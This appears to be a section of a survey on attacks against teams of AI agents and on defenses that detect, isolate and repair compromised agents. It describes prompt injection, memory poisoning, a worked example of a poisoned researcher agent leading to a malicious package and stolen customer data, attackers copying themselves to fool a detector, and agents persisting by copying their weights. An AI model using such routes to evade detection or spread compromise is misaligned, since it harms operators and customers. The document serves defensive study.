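The papers on the three detectors also measure attack success in different ways. Wang and colleagues count the agents that misbehave or answer incorrectly, so their figure includes honest mistakes. Xu and colleagues use the probability that an attack achieves its aim. For prompt injection on common-sense questions with no defense, Xu and colleagues report a rate of 91%, while Miao and colleagues report 33% to 50%. The models and attacks also differed, so the figures don't show which team of agents was more vulnerable. Yang and colleagues recommend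 stating the unit in the name, such as "per-run attack success rate", and defining what counts as a success.

Many evaluations also don't show whether working in a team made any difference. Yang and colleagues identified 21 works on attacks that could also affect a single agent, but only six of these compared a team with a single agent. If a hidden instruction fools both a single agent and a team 60% of the time, working in a team has neither caused the problem nor made it worse.

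In 42 of the 44 works, the team's members stayed the same throughout. The other two let agents create new ones to a limited extent, under a single administrator. These tests therefore reveal little about attackers that join partway through, return under a new name or make copies of themselves. Copying could be especially effective against BlindGuard, which compares each agent with its team. If an attacker added enough copies of itself, its behavior would become the norm and the detector would flag the honest agents.

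## Isolating an AI agent during a task and repairing the damage

When a car stops accepting another car's messages, the sender's influence on it usually ends within seconds, because a beacon describes where a car is at one moment and is of little use once newer ones arrive. The effects may last longer if a driver has already braked or changed route, or if other cars are still relaying a false warning. But the receiver doesn't have to search for old beacons and work out which of its later decisions relied on them.

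An AI agent's messages last longer than a vehicle's because other agents keep them in their context (the text a model uses to write its next response), copy them into summaries and plans, and base finished work on them. Yang and colleagues point out that this stored material can bring back an attacker's influence after the original exchange has ended. Jing and colleagues note that shared memory makes a team of agents much harder to return to an earlier, clean state than a single agent.

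Isolating an AI agent stops harm from spreading further. This *containment* is usually enough with a car, but an AI agent's task also needs *recovery*, which means finding and removing the harm that has already spread and restoring the work.

### How far harm spreads between agents

Jing and colleagues describe *Prompt Infection*, a 2024 study in which one compromised agent passed malicious instructions to others through their ordinary messages. They also cite *NetSafe* (2024) as part of the evidence that a team's communication pattern affects how fast a compromise spreads and how hard it is to contain. *MESA* (2026) similarly argues that the effect of bad content on a team's final result depends on the channels the content passes through.

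*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams with four communication patterns. The table gives the attack success rate (%) without defense for three of them: the chain, the star and the tree, in which messages branch out from one agent.

| Attack | Chain | Tree | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, common-sense questions | 52.0 | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| Prompt injection, general knowledge | 40.7 | 42.3 | 55.0 |
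| Prompt injection, mathematics | 24.7 | 23.3 | 26.0 |
| Attacks through tools | 44.0 | 48.3 | 41.3 |
| Poisoned memory | 29.3 | 35.0 | 34.3 |

The star was the most vulnerable of the three patterns on average, at 43%, compared with 40% for the tree and 38% for the chain. But it did best against attacks through tools, so no pattern was safest in every case. The type of task affected vulnerability more than the pattern did.

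Harm also spread as the agents kept talking. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the share of agents that behaved maliciously or answered incorrectly rose over three rounds from 15.1% to 20.9% in teams of 20 (about one more agent) and from 13.3% to 17.3% in teams of 50 (about two more). These agents only answered questions, and only for three rounds. A team that works for days on shared files has many more opportunities to pass on an error.

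### Blocking a single message

The mildest response is to stop one message and leave every agent in place. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this before the message reaches its recipient. It argues that defenses can act too late if they wait for an agent to produce harmful output, because nobody can recover private data once an agent has sent it out.

SAIGuard represents each agent, and the team as a whole, as a list of numbers. For each incoming message, a graph neural network estimates how those numbers would change as the message's influence spread from agent to agent. A second network, trained only on normal runs, then reconstructs the result. It reconstructs unfamiliar patterns poorly, so a large error suggests an attack.

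The threshold for an alarm is

median + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD,

where the median comes from the errors in normal runs and MAD is the median distance from that median. If five normal runs had errors of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4, the median would be 2, the MAD would be 1 and the threshold would be about 6.4.

If a suspicious message comes from outside the team, SAIGuard blocks it. If an attacker has altered a message between two honest agents, SAIGuard deletes the message and prompts the sender to write it again.

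Shi and colleagues tested teams of eight agents, with three attacks in each, and compared SAIGuard with six defenses that isolate suspect agents. XG-Guard performed best of the six on average. The table gives attack success rates (%), averaged over four communication patterns.

| Attack | No defense | XG-Guard | SAIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 19.3 | 9.1 | 8.5 |
| Attacks through tools | 54.1 | 17.5 | 9.6 |
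| Poisoned memory | 51.2 | 39.0 | 3.4 |
| Messages altered on the way | 14.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Average task accuracy was 63.8% without a defense, 80.1% with XG-Guard, which isolates agents, and 89.8% with SAIGuard, which blocks messages.

Most of SAIGuard's advantage came from its results against memory-poisoning attacks, where the comparison is uncertain. Shi and colleagues report that these attacks still succeeded 39.7% of the time against G-Safeguard, another defense that isolates agents. Zhou and colleagues measured 18.0% for the same defense, and Yan and colleagues measured 11% to 18%. The teams used different setups, so SAIGuard's true lead may be much smaller than the table shows.

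SAIGuard raises an alarm if the error for any agent, or for the whole team, exceeds a threshold, so false alarms could become a problem in large teams. If normal errors followed a bell curve, each would exceed the threshold about 0.13% of the time. For a team of eight, SAIGuard checks nine errors per message, which would produce false alarms on about 1.2% of messages if the errors were independent. In a team of 80, the largest that Shi and colleagues tested, the rate would be about 10%. Only one message is lost with each false alarm, and the sender can often write another.

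Rewriting doesn't help if the sender is compromised. In the payment example, the researcher still has the poisoned web page in its context, so it would probably include the same malicious instruction in its second summary. SAIGuard would have to block the page before the researcher read it.

### Cutting links, correcting an agent or removing it

If an agent keeps sending bad messages, the system can cut its links to the other agents, as G-Safeguard does. The agent may continue to run, but the others no longer receive its output. How much this disrupts the team depends on the agent's position in the network. In an eight-agent star, cutting off an outer agent removes one link, but cutting off the central agent removes all seven, so none of the agents can communicate.

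A system can also try to correct the agent. In AgentXposed, a 2025 defense by Xie and colleagues, the *Guide* mode tries to redirect a suspect agent's reasoning, and the *Kick* mode removes the agent from the team. Zhou and colleagues tested both modes on GPT-4o-mini agents. The table gives the percentage of agents that behaved maliciously or answered incorrectly after three rounds.

| Attack | No defense | Guide | Kick |
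|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, common-sense questions | 59.3 | 55.3 | 49.0 |
| Prompt injection, general knowledge | 41.0 | 42.0 | 40.7 |
| Prompt injection, school mathematics | 18.0 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| Attacks through tools | 67.5 | 49.0 | 50.3 |
| Poisoned memory | 38.3 | 27.0 | 25.3 |

AgentXposed's Guide and Kick modes both helped against poisoned memory and attacks through tools, but they lowered accuracy in mathematics. The majority of agents gave the right answer to 81.7% of the mathematics questions without a defense, 75.0% with Guide and 65.0% with Kick. One possible reason is that AgentXposed flagged honest agents as suspicious, so Kick removed some that had the right answer. Yan and colleagues also found that AgentXposed worsened results in mathematics. However, both teams were promoting rival systems and may not have set up AgentXposed as well as its designers would have.

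Correction keeps an agent's skills in the team, so it is attractive for an honest agent that has picked up a false belief. It is a poor choice for an agent that is deceiving the others, which can pretend to accept the correction.

### Resetting the conversation

A system can discard the recent conversation and let the same agents try again, without deciding which agent to remove. *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Barbi, Yoran and Geva, 2025) tested this on agents that fail through confusion. The paper defines a "rogue" agent as one whose errors cause the team to fail, whatever the reason for those errors.

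The monitor uses entropy, among other measures, to gauge how uncertain an agent is when it chooses an action. If an agent in a detective game gives one suspect a probability of 97% and another 3%, the entropy is about 0.2 bits. If it divides the probability evenly among four suspects, the entropy is 2 bits. A simple classifier, trained on earlier games, uses these measures to estimate the team's chance of success and triggers a reset if the chance is too low.

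In one version of the game, one agent knows what the culprit looks like and another has descriptions of all the suspects. They have to exchange information before the first agent makes an accusation, because accusing someone ends the game. Allowing one reset raised the success rate by 6.1 percentage points for GPT-4o, 10.6 for a Llama model and 10.3 for a Qwen model. In a second version, where every agent knows some facts about the culprit and can make the accusation, one reset raised it by 4.1 to 7.0 points. Allowing a second reset increased the average gain from 9.0 to 11.8 points in the first version but didn't help in the second.

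A full restart was possible because the agents had only exchanged information. Barbi and colleagues also used a simulation in which agents catch fish from a shared lake. A reset cannot put the fish back, so the system could reset only the latest discussion. The remaining fish double before each round, up to the original number. If the lake starts with 100 fish and the agents catch 80, there will be 40 in the next round. Even if nobody fishes, it takes two more rounds to get back to 100. Resetting the discussion still improved results by up to 20%, because better discussions can prevent the next bad catch.

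The method suits faulty agents better than compromised ones. A hijacked agent may choose a harmful action with complete confidence, so a monitor that looks for uncertainty would not intervene. A reset also doesn't remove a problem whose source is outside the conversation, since the researcher would open the same web page again.

### Repairing everyone affected

The most thorough response deals with both attackers and infected agents, which are honest agents that have adopted an attacker's false conclusion. Zhou and colleagues' system, INFA-Guard, estimates separately whether each agent is an attacker and whether it is infected. It bases these estimates on the agent's latest message, how that message differs from the previous one, and the average of the agent's messages so far. An honest agent that suddenly changes its position may have become infected.

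INFA-Guard also uses the fact that an infected agent must have caught the infection from a neighbor. If it classifies an agent as infected but all the agent's neighbors as honest, at least one of those classifications must be wrong. The system then either reclassifies the agent as honest or changes a neighbor's classification.

The defense replaces attackers and has a language model remove false content from infected agents' replies. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of misbehaving agents fell from 45% to 11%, averaged over the five types of attack in the AgentXposed table. The models read 7.2% more text and wrote 9.3% more with the defense in place. It also stopped the spread in larger teams. In teams of 50, the share of misbehaving agents declined slightly over three rounds, from 10.2% to 9.2%.

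INFA-Guard replaces an attacking agent with a copy of the agent it rates least suspicious, including that agent's role, memory and tools. This keeps the communication pattern intact and makes sense when all the agents are answering the same question, but it would cause trouble in many real teams, where agents have different roles. If the payment team's coder were the attacker, INFA-Guard might replace it with a second reviewer, leaving the team without a coder.

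PropGuard, the system by Yan and colleagues, tries to repair the history of the conversation. It works in four steps:

1. It draws a map of what each agent received, remembered and wrote in every round, and gives each response a risk score.
2. Starting from the riskiest responses, a trained inspector model follows the links between agents and rounds to find other suspicious steps.
3. The system decides which of these steps were harmful and whether the cause was a message, a tool, a memory or the agent itself. A harmful step with no harmful step before it counts as a source.
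4. It repairs the source, for example by cleaning a memory, and has the affected agents redo everything that followed.

The table gives averages over five types of attack. A defense generally counts as successful if most of the agents gave the right answer or resisted the attack.

| | No defense | INFA-Guard | PropGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: attack success rate | 38% | 20% | 10% |
| Chain: tasks defended successfully | 63% | 81% | 89% |
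| Tree: attack success rate | 40% | 19% | 10% |
| Tree: tasks defended successfully | 64% | 81% | 92% |

Attacks through tools succeeded against INFA-Guard 20% of the time in both the chain and the tree, compared with 2.1% in its designers' own tests, which used random communication patterns.

How much work PropGuard has to redo depends on how much the agents communicate. Suppose eight agents talk for three rounds and one makes a harmful statement in the first. If everyone reads everything, all eight agents have to redo the second and third rounds, which is 16 responses. In a chain, the statement reaches only one more agent per round, so the agents have to redo at most five responses.

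Redoing the conversation can't undo an email or payment that an agent has already sent. It also fails if PropGuard misses the source, because the agents will then pick up the same false information again. PropGuard's inspector was trained on simulated attacks for which the researchers knew exactly how the harm spread, and real attacks don't come with that record.

### A poisoned researcher, removed too late

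The payment example shows how much can be left to repair. Suppose the researcher reads the poisoned page at 10:00 and sends its summary at 10:05. The planner saves the summary to memory and creates a task from it. At 10:20 the coder installs the malicious package, and at 10:40 the reviewer approves the change, which goes live. A detector flags the researcher at 10:45, and the system removes it.

The removal prevents any further bad summaries, but the planner can still create new tasks from the old one. The shop's operator would have to find and undo the following:

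| What remains | What to do |
|---|---|
| The poisoned web page | Block it, so that the next researcher doesn't read it |
| The summary in the planner's memory | Delete it, along with any notes that repeat it in other words |
| Tasks based on the summary | Cancel them and plan again from clean information |
| The package on the coder's computer | Rebuild the computer from a clean copy |
| Code that uses the package | Rewrite it, or return to the version from before 10:20 |
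| The reviewer's approval | Withdraw it, so that nobody relies on it later |
| Passwords and keys that the package could read | Replace them |
| The live shop | Take the change offline |
| Customer data that the package has already sent out | Nothing can bring it back, so warn the customers |

The planner's memory may be the hardest to clean. A simple search will find any of the researcher's exact words, but the planner may have written "use the provider's recommended installer" without recording where this came from. According to Yang and colleagues, how a team stores information determines whether anyone can later trace, revoke or repair what agents derived from it. If each note had a label listing its sources, the operator could find every note based on the poisoned page, as long as agents kept the labels when they rewrote the notes.

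It is simpler to restore everything, including the agents' memories, to a copy saved before 10:00. If the team saves a copy every hour, this loses at most an hour and 45 minutes of work, but that includes all the work unrelated to the attack. The operator also has to know when the attack began. If the poisoned summary had sat unused in the planner's memory for three weeks, all the recent copies would contain it. In either case, the operator would still have to replace the passwords and warn the customers.

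### What US guidance says about containment

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance on incidents with highly capable AI agents. It is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate such agents, though it may also apply to companies that use them. It treats containment and recovery as separate stages. Shutting down unwanted activity is part of the response, while recovery includes verifying and strengthening containment before the agents resume work.

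Most of the detailed advice on containment concerns preparation. Organizations should restrict agents to their intended communication channels and limit their network access, if possible to a list of approved destinations. They should look for ways an agent could persist, such as by copying its model weights, and build mechanisms to block, contain or terminate it quickly. The agencies also recommend single-use infrastructure where possible. Discarding a computer after each task leaves less to clean up but could destroy evidence, so an organization would need to store its logs elsewhere.

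*US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) presents the ten practices as a response to rogue agents. The agencies define "rogue" more narrowly than the word might suggest. Their definition covers significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed, so an action caused by prompt injection doesn't count as the main cause of a rogue-agent incident. AISI's agents would fit the definition because they attacked real targets on their own, but the payment team's researcher agent would not, though much of the same advice would help contain it.

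In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticizes NIST's playbook for leaving victims exposed. One of its ten practices is for organizations to coordinate with affected parties, but this is voluntary. In the payment example, the customers would depend on the shop to find out what the package had taken and tell them.

### When to remove an agent

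Detectors make mistakes, so an operator has to weigh the cost of removing an honest agent against the harm a rogue one could do. Let *p* be the probability that the suspect is rogue, *C* the cost of removing it if it is honest, *L* the harm it would cause if it is rogue and stays, and *s* the share of that harm that removal would prevent. Removal is worthwhile if *psL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *sL*).

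The table applies this to a researcher that could cause $10,000 of harm. The other figures are also invented.

| Situation | Cost if it is honest | Share of harm prevented | Act if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back one message until someone checks it | $20 | 100% | 0.2% |
| Remove one of several similar researchers | $100 | 100% | 1% |
| Remove the only researcher | $5,000 | 100% | 33% |
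| Remove the only researcher after its summary has spread | $5,000 | 10% | 83% |

A system can hold back a message on very weak evidence, because doing so by mistake does little harm. This assumes the harm can only come through that message. Removing the only research agent requires much stronger evidence. An attribution method that was right 72% of the time would be good enough before the summary spread but not afterward, when the operator would do better to spend the money on cleaning the planner's memory.

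The case for removal is stronger when the possible harm is greater. If a rogue coder could cause $1 million of damage by draining the shop's accounts, and removing an honest one would cost $5,000, the threshold for removal would be only 0.5%. At that threshold, most of the removed agents could be honest and the policy would still save money. The operator could avoid many of these mistaken removals by first blocking the coder's access to the accounts, which would eliminate most of the danger while letting the coder continue other work.

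Poor records can lead an organization to shut down much more than one agent. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that organizations may suspend the whole system unnecessarily if they can't establish how far an AI incident has spread.

Operators can limit the disruption from isolating an agent by keeping a tested spare for every role that only one agent fills. The spare should start with clean instructions and should not access the team's shared memory until someone has checked that memory.
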